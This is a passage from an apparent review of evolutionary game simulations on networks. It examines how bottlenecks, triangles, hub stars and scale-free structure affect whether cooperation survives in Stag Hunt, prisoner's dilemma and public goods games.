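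Another test targeted players with at least one neighbour of higher degree, who should be at the receiving end of a bottleneck. Rewiring around them almost eliminated the mixtures, while rewiring around everyone else had a much smaller effect. Roca and colleagues take this to confirm that traps form where a player has a better-connected neighbour.

The comparison would be more convincing if the two groups were of similar size. A player belongs to the other group only if none of its neighbours has more neighbours than it does. Probably only a minority of players in a network with many hubs meet this condition, so rewiring around them may simply change less of the network. Each swap also affects four players, so it can disturb links between low-degree and high-degree players even when it targets a player in the other group.

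### The same number of triangles

None of these tests separates the effect of triangles from that of bottlenecks, because the triple counts include both triangles and open chains. A rewiring that breaks up the triples usually destroys triangles too. Roca and colleagues therefore accepted a pair-keeping swap only if the new links belonged to as many triangles as the old ones had, which kept the total number of triangles in the network constant.

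The mixtures still disappeared, and the population switched abruptly from full cooperation to full defection as T rose, just as it did on the rewired network with far fewer triangles. The triangles affected only the value of T at which the switch occurred, much as they do on lattices. On this evidence, triangles help decide which strategy wins, but having many of them does not keep both alive. Roca and colleagues conclude that clustering is irrelevant to topological traps.

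That conclusion is too broad, because the rewiring kept the number of triangles but not their location. Players with few neighbours, whose links had to stay in place for the mixtures to survive, belonged to fewer triangles afterwards. Roca and colleagues noticed this loss and regard it as part of the change in triples that removes the traps. It also means the experiment didn't test whether triangles around these players contribute to the mixtures.

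Such triangles could contribute by using up links. If four players with three neighbours each are all linked to one another, they have no links left for anyone else. If one of them has a fourth neighbour outside the group, that link is the group's only connection to the rest of the network. If the same players instead had fewer links to one another and more to outsiders, several routes could lead into the group. At a fixed degree, more triangles within groups may therefore leave fewer detours between groups.

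Serrano and Boguñá, in *Clustering in complex networks. II. Percolation properties*, found a similar pattern in artificial networks. They built three networks with the same degree distribution: one without clustering, one with separate triangles, and one in which many triangles shared links. When they removed a small fraction of links at random, the largest connected part shrank faster in the network with shared links than in the unclustered one. After they removed more links, the order reversed. The network with shared links has a dense core that is hard to break up, but its outer parts evidently depend on a few links.

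Orsini and colleagues provide a more direct comparison because they worked with PGP itself. They generated random networks that shared some of PGP's properties and measured the spectral gap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of the matrix that records who is linked to whom. A larger gap indicates that the parts of a network are better connected to one another.

| Network | Spectral gap |
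|---|---|
| PGP | 4.25 |
| Random, with the same degrees | 5.51 |
| Random, with the same pairs | 18.01 |
| Random, with the same pairs and average clustering | 17.55 |
| Random, with the same pairs and the same clustering at each degree | 4.71 |

Restoring PGP's average clustering barely changed the gap. Restoring the clustering separately for players of each degree brought the gap nearly back to its original value. So the poor connections between PGP's parts appear to depend on where its triangles are rather than on its average clustering.

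The gap is only a rough guide to traps, because it was also small when the random networks matched PGP only in its degrees, and Roca and colleagues found no lasting mixtures on networks of that kind. Running the Stag Hunt on networks that keep the clustering at each degree would be a better test. If mixtures returned, triangles around players with few neighbours would be part of the explanation, perhaps because they help create the bottlenecks. If mixtures didn't return, the case against triangles would be much stronger.

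### Dead ends and trees

Roca and colleagues also looked for bottlenecks directly. They counted the players who belong to no 2-component, which they define as a set of players who each have at least two neighbours within the set. In the five-person network, Ada, Ben and Cleo form such a set, while Dan and Eve are in the tree-like tail outside it. Most players on PGP are in tree-like regions, but far fewer on URV are.

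The count detects dead ends but misses other bottlenecks. If Eve belonged to a second triangle at the far end of the tail, all the players would be in one 2-component, because Dan would have two neighbours in it, but the Cleo–Dan link would still be a bridge. The count may therefore miss some of the sparse links between communities that the 2008 papers emphasise.

It also includes players who trap nothing. Under unconditional imitation, a defector whose only neighbour is a cooperating hub copies the hub at the first opportunity, even though the defector sits at a dead end. Such players stay at dead ends however the rewiring moves their links, as long as their degree stays at 1. Roca and colleagues compared only the two original networks. Comparing PGP with its rewired versions would have shown whether the mixtures disappear along with the longer branches.

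Their last test avoids real networks altogether. A Barabási-Albert network grows by adding players one at a time, each of whom links to a fixed number of existing players and prefers those who already have many links. The result is a network with very uneven degrees and few triangles. Roca and colleagues grew networks of 10,000 players and ran the same Stag Hunt games:

| Links made by each new player | Average degree | Detours | Lasting mixtures |
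|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | None, because the network is a tree | Strong |
| 2 | 4 | Many | None |
| 4 | 8 | Many | None |

The clustering coefficient was below 0.01 in all three cases, and 0 in the tree, so lasting mixtures don't require triangles. Uneven degrees don't guarantee lasting mixtures, since the two denser networks also have hubs.

The comparison is less clear about detours, because the denser networks have more links as well as more routes. Each player has more neighbours to earn from and to copy, and either change could help a strategy spread. But average degree can't be the whole explanation, because PGP still has lasting mixtures even though its average degree is 4.55, compared with 4 for the Barabási-Albert network. One difference is that PGP has a great many dead ends, while the Barabási-Albert network has none because every newcomer makes two links.

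The results from the tree and the rewired networks are good evidence that bottlenecks can stop a Stag Hunt population from settling on one strategy, even without triangles. The evidence that bottlenecks are the only cause of the mixtures on PGP is weaker, because no experiment added detours to PGP while keeping everything else the same.

### Other networks and the prisoner's dilemma

Two real networks are too few to establish how common such traps are, and only one of the two had many. *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* adds a third, a coauthorship network of 1,024 genetic programming researchers, along with artificial social networks that have clear communities. Many runs of the Stag Hunt on these networks ended in a mixture of strategies, while almost every run ended with a single strategy on random graphs and Barabási-Albert networks with similar average degrees.

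The players in that study each chose the strategy with the highest payoff against their neighbours' current strategies, a rule called best response, rather than copying anyone. Along the diagonal S = −T, such a player cooperates only if more than a fraction T of its neighbours do. A community of defectors can therefore persist if each member has most of its neighbours inside the community, even if everyone has the same degree. This supports the idea that sparse links between communities preserve mixtures, but unequal degrees are less important here than in the traps on PGP. The mixtures were also fragile, and most populations settled on one strategy when players made a mistake in 2% of their decisions.

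The evidence is thinner for the prisoner's dilemma. Roca and colleagues found lasting mixtures on PGP in part of the prisoner's dilemma square, and these disappeared when a rewiring preserved only degrees. The selective rewirings, the triangle test and the Barabási-Albert comparison all followed the diagonal of the Stag Hunt square, so they don't show which features of PGP let cooperators survive in a prisoner's dilemma. The earlier simulations by Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez covered temptations from 1 to 2, but with S at 0, on the border of the Snowdrift game. Their one rewiring also preserved only degrees.

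Bottlenecks probably don't explain all of the cooperation in those earlier simulations. Near T = 2, about 15% of the players on URV still cooperated, although the network has few dead ends and many links between its communities. Rewiring it at random increased the number of cooperators, so their survival did not depend on keeping the communities apart.

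## Blocks and stars: which cooperators survive high temptation

Some cooperators also survive high temptation on graphs that have no communities, no dead ends and no differences in degree. Segovia-Martin examined two such graphs, sorted the surviving groups of cooperators by shape, and found that nearly all the groups had one of a few shapes.

Segovia-Martin used two graphs of 10,000 players each, a Moore lattice of 100 by 100 cells whose opposite edges join up and a random regular graph of degree 8. S was 0, half the players cooperated at the start, and everyone updated at once by unconditional imitation. Segovia-Martin tried 24 values of T from 1 to 2, with 1,000 runs for each, and stopped every run after about 100 rounds. A program then labelled each connected group of cooperators as a rectangle, a star, a chain or some other shape. It counted a group as stable if it had the same members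 in the last two rounds.

The average share of cooperators at the end was:

| T | Moore lattice | Random regular graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 1.15 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 1.45 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 1.55 | 0.88 | 0.003 |
| 1.60 | 0.43 | 0.002 |
| 1.65 | 0.21 | 0.003 |
| 1.67 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 1.80 | 0.00005 | 0.004 |
| 2.00 | 0.000008 | 0.0003 |

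At T = 1.55, 88% of the players on the lattice cooperated, compared with 0.3% on the random graph. Players on both graphs have eight fixed neighbours, so the gap must come from how the links are arranged. Above T = 5/3, the random graph has more cooperators than the lattice. At T = 1.80 it had about 80 times as many, although that is still only about 40 players in 10,000.

### Why the curves have steps

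As in Kuperman and Risau-Gusman's simulations, cooperation changes in steps because the ranking of payoffs changes only at certain values of T. When S = 0, each of these values is a cooperator's number of cooperating neighbours divided by a defector's. For degree 8, ten of them lie between 1 and 2: 8/7, 7/6, 6/5, 5/4, 4/3, 7/5, 3/2, 8/5, 5/3 and 7/4. The ranking stays the same between 7/4 and 2, and Segovia-Martin's results for T = 1.80, 1.85, 1.90 and 1.95 are indeed identical.

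Durán and Mulet, in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs*, had already explained the steps on random regular graphs in this way, using the same game and essentially the same copying rule. They found three ranges of T. Applied to degree 8, their conditions are:

- Below 8/7, a cooperator with just one more cooperating neighbour than a defector always earns more than that defector.
- Between 8/7 and 3/2, a lead of one is enough only for cooperators with few cooperating neighbours. In this range, the population could keep changing indefinitely.
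- Above 3/2, a lead of one is no longer enough, with a single exception. A cooperator with two cooperating neighbours still earns more than a defector with one, because 2 is more than T.

Segovia-Martin's random graph has the same three ranges of T. Up to T = 1.10, most cooperators belonged to one very large group. At T = 1.45, there were about 180 unstable groups per run, most of them single cooperators. Above T = 3/2, the population soon settled into a few groups that never changed.

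On the lattice, straight fronts of cooperators advance as long as T is below 5/3. Above 8/5, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns more than 8, the most any cooperator can earn, so defection spreads from the corners of blocks of defectors. Between 8/5 and 5/3, each strategy therefore keeps invading the other. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, the share of cooperators then settles at an average that hardly depends on how the population started. *Necessity and Chance*, a review of chaos in ecology and evolution, puts this average at about 32% when players also play against themselves, which moves the range of T to between 1.8 and 2.

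Segovia-Martin instead attributes the low cooperation in this range to runs that ended while cooperators were still spreading. This is probably part of the reason. At T = 1.65, the standard deviation between runs was 0.14 around a mean of 0.21, which seems too large for 10,000 players who had reached a steady balance. But if the review is right, the strategies would have kept competing in longer runs, and cooperation would not have reached the 88% seen at T = 1.55.

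### How a star holds its members

Above T = 5/3, every stable group on the lattice was a full rectangle at least three cells wide in both directions. At T = 1.70, 77% of them were 3 by 3 blocks, in which the centre player earns 8 and keeps the others cooperating.

On the random graph, most of the stable groups above T = 1.5 were stars. The most common had nine members, a hub and its eight neighbours (called leaves). The next most common had 16 members, two linked hubs with seven leaves each. From T = 1.65 to 1.95, these two shapes made up 80 to 90% of the stable groups.

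With T = 1.8, the payoffs in and around a star of nine are:

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff | Best-paid neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 8 | 8 | A leaf, with 1 |
| Leaf | 1 | 1 | The hub, with 8 |
| Defector next to a leaf | 1 | 1.8 | At most 1.8 |

Each leaf has seven defecting neighbours who earn more than it does, but it keeps cooperating because the hub earns even more. The defectors don't copy the leaf because it earns only 1. The star therefore neither grows nor shrinks. If nothing disturbs it, it lasts for any T below 8, far beyond the range of the prisoner's dilemma studied here. A negative S wouldn't change this, because the hub has no defecting neighbours.

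Three cooperators linked in a row are enough to start a star, as they were in Kuperman and Risau-Gusman's somewhat harsher game. The middle one earns 2 and converts its six other neighbours, who earn T each. In a row of four cooperators, the middle two each earn 2 and convert their remaining neighbours, which produces the star with two hubs and 14 leaves.

At T = 2 the middle cooperator earns no more than the defectors around it, so it can't convert them. The number of stable groups per run fell from 2.8 at T = 1.95 to 0.3 at T = 2, and a few of the survivors were rows of three. Most of the stars at slightly lower temptation therefore probably grew from a cooperator with only two cooperating neighbours.

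Small groups of cooperators cannot survive high temptation on the lattice. At T = 1.7, the members of a 2 by 2 square earn 3 each, while the defectors facing its sides earn 3.4, so the square vanishes in one round. A 2 by 3 block also falls apart. This probably explains why Segovia-Martin found about 2.1 stable groups per run on the random graph at T = 1.70 and only 0.23 on the lattice.

### How a stray cooperator destroys a star

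A hub with m cooperating neighbours converts a defecting neighbour if

m > qT,

where q is the number of cooperators next to that defector, including the hub. If the hub is the only one, two cooperating neighbours are enough for any T below 2. A stray cooperator on the far side of the defector makes the condition stricter.

For example, take a hub with three cooperating and five defecting neighbours, and let T = 1.7. Four of the defectors are linked to no other cooperator, so they earn 1.7 each and copy the hub, which earns 3. The fifth is also linked to a stray cooperator, so it earns 3.4 and keeps defecting. The hub earns less than this defector, so it copies it in the same round. The hub now defects among seven cooperators and earns 11.9, so all seven copy it in the next round, leaving no cooperators in the star. At T = 1.4, the fifth defector would earn only 2.8 and would copy the hub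 like the others.

For a hub with three cooperating neighbours, a single stray cooperator is therefore harmless below T = 3/2 and fatal above it. The last large drop in cooperation on the random graph also occurs at this value. Larger incomplete stars are less fragile than Segovia-Martin suggests. According to the paper, a hub with five cooperating neighbours can't convert a defector with two when T is 1.6 or more, but by the paper's own condition it can at T = 1.6, because 5 > 2 × 1.6 = 3.2. At that value, only a defector with at least four cooperating neighbours can resist such a hub.

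Defectors with at least five cooperating neighbours are common at the start, when half the players cooperate. On the random graph, each neighbour of a cooperator has a one in four chance of being such a defector. When T is above 8/5, these defectors earn more than any cooperator can, so all their cooperating neighbours start to defect. The chance that a cooperator has no such neighbour is (3/4)⁸, or about 10%. At least 90% of the cooperators therefore defect in the first round, and stars can form only from the few who remain.

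### Too few groups, or groups that fail

Segovia-Martin concludes that cooperation collapses because too few durable groups form, not because durable groups break down. A complete star is as stable at T = 1.9 as at T = 1.2, and an isolated 3 by 3 block survives up to T = 8/3. As temptation rises, fewer incomplete groups reach these shapes before they are destroyed by defectors that earn high payoffs from stray cooperators. On this view, the level of cooperation at high temptation depends on rare events in the first few rounds.

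The argument works fairly well for the random graph, since the arithmetic of a complete star doesn't change between T = 1 and T = 2. However, the number of stars doesn't fall steadily as temptation rises, as the argument implies it should. The number of stable groups per run rose from 1.0 at T = 1.60 to 2.8 at T = 1.80 and dropped only at T = 2. One possible reason for the rise is that higher temptation removes stray cooperators sooner, leaving fewer to interfere with the remaining groups.

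On the lattice, the argument explains only part of the collapse. Cooperation fell from 88% at T = 1.55 to 21% at T = 1.65, although 3 by 3 blocks can still grow at both values. But the fall from 21% to 0.02% comes exactly at T = 5/3, where the blocks stop growing. Under unconditional imitation, a straight front advances one row per round as long as the payoff difference at the front, 5 − 3T, is positive, so growth stops all at once. Blocks that have already formed survive but no longer spread. Segovia-Martin instead treats the payoff difference as a growth speed that shrinks gradually to zero.

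The point at which groups are counted as formed also matters. A 3 by 3 block and a star of nine each require nine particular players to cooperate. When half the players cooperate at random, the chance of this is 1 in 512, so either graph should start with about 20 such groups. At T = 1.70, only 0.23 blocks per run remained on the lattice. Most of the initial blocks must therefore have failed, because they were surrounded by a mixture of cooperators and defectors with high payoffs. A complete group is safe only after most of the other cooperators nearby have disappeared.

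### A block is a star with triangles

A 3 by 3 block and a star both consist of a hub and its eight neighbours. On the Moore lattice, those neighbours have 12 links among themselves, while on the random graph they usually have none.

These links, which form triangles with the hub, determine whether the group can grow:

| | Star on the random graph | 3 by 3 block on the lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Hub earns | 8 | 8 |
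| Best-paid cooperator at the edge earns | 1 | 5 |
| Best-paid defector outside earns | T | 3T |
| Grows if | T < 1 | T < 5/3 |
| Survives in isolation if | T < 8 | T < 8/3 |

The triangles raise the income of the cooperators at the block's edge from 1 to as much as 5, which lets the block convert its surroundings at temptations where a star can't. They also let a defector outside the block exploit three members at once, which lowers the temptation the group can withstand. So triangles help cooperators spread, but a group can persist without them, and they make an isolated group slightly less secure.

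The simulations fit both parts of this account. At T = 1.55, where blocks grow but stars don't, cooperation was almost 300 times as common on the lattice as on the random graph. At T = 1.80, where neither grows, the random graph had more cooperators, because three surviving cooperators are enough to start a star.

In both shapes, the hub's neighbours all cooperate. Segovia-Martin proposes that the most common survivors at high temptation will also have such a hub on any graph where all players have the same degree, at least when S is 0 and players use unconditional imitation. The reason, which Durán and Mulet had already noted, is that a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate earns the most in its neighbourhood, so it never switches. Both papers found this on regular graphs, and Segovia-Martin tested only degree 8.

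### Two uses of the word "trap"

Segovia-Martin calls the stars and blocks themselves topological traps. Roca and colleagues had used the term for "obstacles to the growth of clusters of equal strategists". Both uses describe the same frozen boundary, although a star preserves cooperation while an obstacle holds it back.

In a star, the boundary runs between each leaf and the defectors next to it. Cooperation can't spread outwards because a leaf earns 1 and the defectors earn T. Defection can't spread inwards because the leaf copies the hub. The boundary stays in place only because both are true. Roca and colleagues' term emphasizes the first fact and Segovia-Martin's the second. The hub, leaf and outside defector have the same roles as Fay, Gus and Hal had on the branch, where the condition T < 1 + S also fails. *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions* defines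 a trap broadly enough to cover both meanings, as any configuration "blocking the system in a certain state", with bottlenecks a particularly simple kind.

The stars show that the two ingredients Roca and colleagues identified, unequal degrees and a lack of redundant paths, aren't necessary for every trap. All degrees are equal on the random regular graph, yet unequal numbers of cooperating neighbours are enough to freeze the boundary. Differences in degree are one way to produce this inequality, and they make it likely to arise in the same places every time. On a random regular graph, almost any player can become the hub of a star, so inspecting the network before the game starts would not reveal where the traps will be.

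The random regular graph also has no dead ends, so Roca and colleagues' count of players in tree-like regions would be zero. There are other routes around nearly every link, but most are long and pass through defectors, so they bring no support to a leaf. The star lacks a second cooperator close enough to help its leaves convert the next player.

Short detours don't always remove a trap either. The Moore lattice has them at every cell, yet a 3 by 3 block of cooperators neither grows nor shrinks between T = 5/3 and T = 8/3, because the extra links also let defectors exploit several cooperators in the block at once. Roca and colleagues' two ingredients may still explain the traps on the key-signing network, where they studied mainly the Stag Hunt.

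### How far the result extends

Segovia-Martin used the same random regular graph for every run, so the exact number of stars may depend partly on that graph. The general pattern probably doesn't, since Durán and Mulet found the same ranges on random graphs of several degrees. But they didn't sort the survivors by shape, so it is unclear whether stars are equally dominant at other degrees.

These traps also preserve very little cooperation. On the lattice, from T = 1.80 to 1.95, about one block survived in every 20 runs. Even the random graph had only about three stable groups per run at these temptations. The stars show that cooperators can persist without triangles, but they make up less than half a percent of the population.

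The copying rule is the most serious limitation. Under the replicator rule, a leaf compares itself with one random neighbour, and seven of its eight neighbours are defectors who earn more than it does. At T = 1.8, it starts to defect with a probability of 7/8 × 0.8/(8 × 1.8), or about 5% per round. It can return to cooperation only by copying the hub, which happens with a probability of about 4.5% per round if the other seven leaves still cooperate and less if they don't. Since all eight leaves are exposed to this risk, the star loses leaves faster than it regains them. Once the hub has fewer than two cooperating neighbours, it earns less than the defectors around it and can defect too.

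Fay could withstand the replicator rule on the branch because four of her five neighbours always cooperated. The leaves of a star are supported only by the hub, so cooperation breaks down across the whole group.

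## Hubs, triangles and traps on uneven networks

Under the replicator rule, the leaves of a star of nine turn to defection, but a much larger star can keep many of its leaves cooperating. Suppose a cooperating hub has 50 neighbours, each with one other neighbour, a defector. With T = 1.8 and S = 0, a cooperating leaf earns 1 and the defector beside it earns 1.8, so the leaf starts to defect with a probability of about 11% per round. It can return to cooperation by copying the hub, which it picks for comparison half the time because it has only two neighbours. Losses and returns balance when about 57% of the leaves cooperate. The hub then earns almost 29, far more than any node near it, so it never switches.

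Hubs like this are common in scale-free networks, where the share of players with k neighbours falls as a power of k, so most players have few neighbours and a handful have very many. The Barabási-Albert network is the best-known example. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in 2005 that cooperation became the dominant strategy on such networks for all the payoffs they tried, in both the Snowdrift game and a prisoner's dilemma with S at 0. Neither triangles nor bottlenecks can explain this result, because Barabási-Albert networks have hardly any triangles and the denser ones have detours around every link.

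### Why a defecting hub loses

A defecting hub earns even more than a cooperating one at first, but its earnings fall as its neighbours copy it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks*, illustrate this with two linked hubs, here called Nora, who cooperates, and Otto, who defects. Each also has 49 neighbours with no other links, all of whom cooperate at the start. With T = 1.5 and S = 0, Nora earns 49 and Otto earns 75.

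Otto's 49 followers earn nothing and see only him, so under the replicator rule they copy him in the first round. From then on Otto earns 1.5, all of it from Nora, while she still earns 49. Nora could have copied Otto in the first round, but the chance was below 1%, partly because she looks at him only once in 50 rounds on average. Now none of her neighbours earns more than she does. Otto looks at Nora equally rarely and copies her after about 80 rounds on average.

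Li and colleagues conclude that Otto's followers will then copy him too, but he first needs a second cooperating neighbour. When Otto switches to cooperation, he earns 1 from Nora, while each follower earns 1.5 from him, so none has a reason to copy him. With a second cooperating neighbour he would earn 2, and his followers would begin to copy him. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the hubs' followers also copied one another at random with a probability of 0.1. This produced the extra cooperators, and Otto's side recovered completely.

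A hub's advantage also depends on links being free. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (2025) describes a model in which both players pay a fixed cost for every link between them. Subtracting this constant from every payoff can change the outcome because players have different numbers of links. On a Barabási-Albert network of 10,000 players with T = 1.1, almost everyone cooperated until the cost reached about 0.58, where cooperation dropped abruptly. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If half of a cooperating hub's neighbours cooperate, it earns an average of 0.5 per link before costs, so above a cost of 0.5 each extra neighbour lowers its total payoff.

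*Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* reports that results on Barabási-Albert networks also depend strongly on how players update their strategies, so the hubs may be less important than they first appeared.

### Links between hubs

Otto recovers because he is linked to Nora and can see her income. Such links between well-connected players are common in a Barabási-Albert network, where the oldest players have the most neighbours and are usually linked to one another. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, tested how much these links matter by comparing Barabási-Albert networks with random networks that had the same degrees. The random networks still had more cooperation than a well-mixed population in all three dilemmas. On the Barabási-Albert networks, however, cooperators survived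 at more negative values of S in the prisoner's dilemma and eliminated defectors throughout the Snowdrift square.

In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues looked at where the cooperators were on the network. They simulated 4,000 players with four neighbours on average, set S to 0, and used the replicator rule. After 5,000 rounds, they followed every player for 10,000 more and sorted them into permanent cooperators, permanent defectors and players who kept switching.

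On Barabási-Albert networks, the permanent cooperators always formed a single connected core that included the hubs, while the permanent defectors formed several separate groups. On random graphs with only mild differences in degree, the permanent cooperators split into several cores as the temptation T rose, which exposed more of them to players who sometimes defected. A core is safe as long as each member with c cooperating neighbours has no defecting neighbour with more than c/T cooperating neighbours. The hubs help because they have many cooperating neighbours and connect groups of cooperators that would otherwise be separate.

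Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, then rewired the Barabási-Albert networks while keeping every player's degree. The single core of permanent cooperators sometimes broke into several, and the number of permanent cooperators fell below even the level on the random graphs. Total cooperation also fell, but it persisted to higher temptation than on the random graphs. Between T = 1.2 and 1.9, most players kept switching between cooperation and defection. Hubs therefore help cooperation even when their links are random, but they help more when they are close to other hubs.

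*From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2012) describes how differences in degree affect the population as a whole. When players have similar degrees, a prisoner's dilemma tends to produce a lasting mixture of strategies. When degrees are very uneven, the population behaves as if it were playing a coordination game such as the Stag Hunt, and tends towards full cooperation or full defection. Bottlenecks obstruct coordination, so they can also matter in a prisoner's dilemma on an uneven network.

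### Triangles around a hub

Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, added triangles to scale-free networks without changing the degree distribution. They used a method by Petter Holme and Beom Jun Kim in which players join the network one at a time and each makes three links. The first link goes to an existing player with a probability proportional to that player's degree. With probability p, each of the other two links goes to a neighbour of the player just chosen, which completes a triangle. Otherwise, it goes to another player chosen in the same way as the first. Raising p from 0 to 1 increased the clustering coefficient from almost 0 to 0.65 without creating a correlation between the degrees of linked players.

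The networks had 5,000 players, S was 0, and everyone used the replicator rule. On the most clustered networks, nearly the whole population cooperated at every temptation up to T = 2, while cooperation on the unclustered networks fell steadily over the same range. Between T = 2 and 2.5, cooperation on the clustered networks dropped to almost nothing and fell below the level on the unclustered ones, where some cooperators survived at higher temptation.

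Assenza and colleagues attribute the gain to links among the hub's followers. Suppose a hub with 20 neighbours has begun to defect, and only two of its followers still cooperate. With T = 1.5, the hub earns 3. If the two followers are linked only to the hub, each earns 0 and copies it with a probability of 3/(20 × 1.5), or 10% per round. If they are also linked to each other, each earns 1 and compares itself with the hub only half the time, so the probability falls to about 3%. The linked followers therefore keep cooperating for longer, and if the hub starts cooperating again before they defect, it can earn from both of them.

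The collapse above T = 2 is also related to the hubs. On the unclustered networks, players with fewer neighbours turned to defection while the best-connected players kept cooperating, and the number of neighbours a player needed to keep cooperating rose with T. On the clustered networks, players began to defect at about the same value of T regardless of how many neighbours they had. As with blocks and stars, triangles help cooperators at moderate temptation but lower the maximum temptation they can withstand.

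### A highly clustered network with less cooperation

Li and colleagues found the opposite effect on a different scale-free network, although they also set S to 0 and used the replicator rule. The network, which Konstantin Klemm and Víctor Eguíluz designed, starts with a few active players who are all linked to one another. Each newcomer links to every active player and becomes active too. One active player then retires and receives no more links, and the players with the most neighbours are the least likely to retire. Its degree distribution matches that of a Barabási-Albert network, but its clustering coefficient is about 5/6.

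With 10,000 players, everyone cooperated on both networks up to T = 1.4. Above that, cooperation fell much faster on the clustered network. At T = 2 with an average degree of 4, the clustered network had half as many cooperators as the Barabási-Albert network. With an average degree of 8, it had none, while about 40% of players cooperated on the Barabási-Albert network.

The hubs are far apart on the clustered network. Newcomers link only to players who are currently active, so the network is a long chain, and a hub's neighbours are mostly players who retired soon after joining. The shortest path between two players with at least 50 neighbours passed through more than 100 others on average, compared with little more than one on the Barabási-Albert network.

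Suppose Nora and Otto are no longer linked to each other, but both are linked to Pia, who has no other neighbours. Otto and all his followers defect. Pia is now in the same position as Gus on the branch. When she copies Nora, she earns 1 and Otto earns 1.5 from her, so he keeps defecting while she switches between cooperating and defecting. This is a bottleneck trap, which Li and colleagues described a year before Roca and colleagues introduced the term. In a simulation with ten players between the hubs, Nora's side kept cooperating, Otto's side almost entirely defected, and about half of the players in between cooperated at any given time.

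Their diagram simplifies the network, which is never only one player wide. With an average degree of 4, two active players connect the older part of the chain to the newer part, and they are linked to each other. Adding a second such player, Quinn, linked to Pia and both hubs, makes every link part of a triangle and so gives it a detour. But if Pia and Quinn both cooperate, they earn 2 each and Otto earns 3 from them, so he still has no reason to switch. With n cooperators in the middle, all linked to one another, each earns n and Otto earns nT. Neither the triangles nor the extra routes help, because Otto exploits all the players in the middle at once.

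Li and colleagues attribute the lower cooperation to long distances and to the way the network grows. Distance alone is unlikely to be the cause, since shortening the paths on lattices had little effect on the final level of cooperation. Cooperation is probably lower because poorly connected players separate the hubs. The comparison can't prove this, because the two networks also differ in clustering and in several other ways.

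### Groups in a hidden space

A group of cooperators can also survive without controlling the hubs if it has few links to the rest of the network. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, studied networks in which every player has a position on a disc. Hubs are near the centre, and players at similar angles are alike in some respect and tend to be linked. The space is hidden because the network consists only of the links, but researchers can estimate the positions from them. Two players near a third are usually near each other, so links between nearby players form triangles.

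Kleineberg set T = 1.2 and S = −0.2 and started with a random half of the players cooperating. Cooperation first declined, and the remaining cooperators clustered at certain angles. Cooperation then spread outwards from there until, in some runs, only the players at the borders kept switching strategies. In other runs, one strategy took over almost completely.

Kleineberg compared different ways of placing the first cooperators in a harsher game, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. The networks had 20,000 players, with six neighbours each on average, and varied in clustering and inequality in degree. Players used the Fermi rule with β = 2, and in every case half of them started as cooperators.

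| First cooperators | Cooperation after 200,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | Very low on all the networks |
| A connected group, wherever it lay in the space | Very low on all the networks |
| Mostly hubs | High if degrees were uneven enough, and higher with more clustering |
| Players at neighbouring angles | Substantial if clustering was high and degrees were not too uneven |

The last arrangement worked when the clustering coefficient was above about 0.5, the group had more than about 1,000 members, and the exponent of the degree distribution was above 2.5. A lower exponent means that degrees are more uneven. Barabási-Albert networks have an exponent of 3. Dividing the same number of cooperators into many small groups reduced their survival.

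Two real networks showed the same contrast. On a map of 5,162 internet providers, with a clustering coefficient of 0.22 and an exponent of 2.1, cooperating hubs sustained cooperation in some games where a group at neighbouring angles couldn't. On a co-authorship network of 1,905 scientists, with a coefficient of 0.66 and an exponent of 3.9, such a group sustained cooperation in some games where the hubs failed.

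Kleineberg attributes the results to the number of links between the group and the outside. Hubs have links across the whole disc, so they bring defectors into contact with the group. On this account, very uneven degrees can harm cooperation. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, also found that more inequality in degree isn't always better.

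Triangles may matter here mainly because they come with fewer links to the outside. In Kleineberg's model, one setting controls how strictly links follow distance, and it changes the numbers of triangles and long links together. The experiment therefore can't separate the support that triangles provide within the group from the isolation that protects it. Isolation seems to be an important part of the explanation, because with an exponent of 2.9 and a clustering coefficient of 0.6, cooperation levelled off at about 50%, its starting share, even on large networks. The group survived without taking over its surroundings.

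### A game for pairs and threes

*Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions*, by Giulio Burgio, Joan Matamalas, Sergio Gómez and Alex Arenas, examines hubs, triangles and traps in the same simulations. The game is a public goods game. Each member of a group decides whether to put 1 into a common pot, a multiplier α increases the total, and all members share it equally whether or not they contributed. For a pair the payoffs are:

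| | The other contributes | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A contributor earns | α − 1 | α/2 − 1 |
| A non-contributor earns | α/2 | 0 |

If α is below 2, a player earns more by keeping their money, whatever the other player does. When the other contributes, keeping it earns α/2, which is more than α − 1. When the other doesn't, keeping it earns 0, while contributing earns α/2 − 1, which is negative. If α is above 1, two contributors still do better than two non-contributors. The pair game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma exactly when α is between 1 and 2.

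Dividing all payoffs by α − 1 gives mutual cooperation its usual value of 1. Then

T = α / (2(α − 1)) and S = 1 − T.

This is the game Kuperman and Risau-Gusman used. A multiplier of α = 1.5 gives T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, the values in Kleineberg's comparison. As α falls from 2 to 4/3, the game moves diagonally across the prisoner's dilemma square, from its mildest corner to its harshest. Dividing the payoffs also changes the strength of selection, so when α = 1.5, β = 1 in the original game corresponds to β = 0.5 in the rescaled one.

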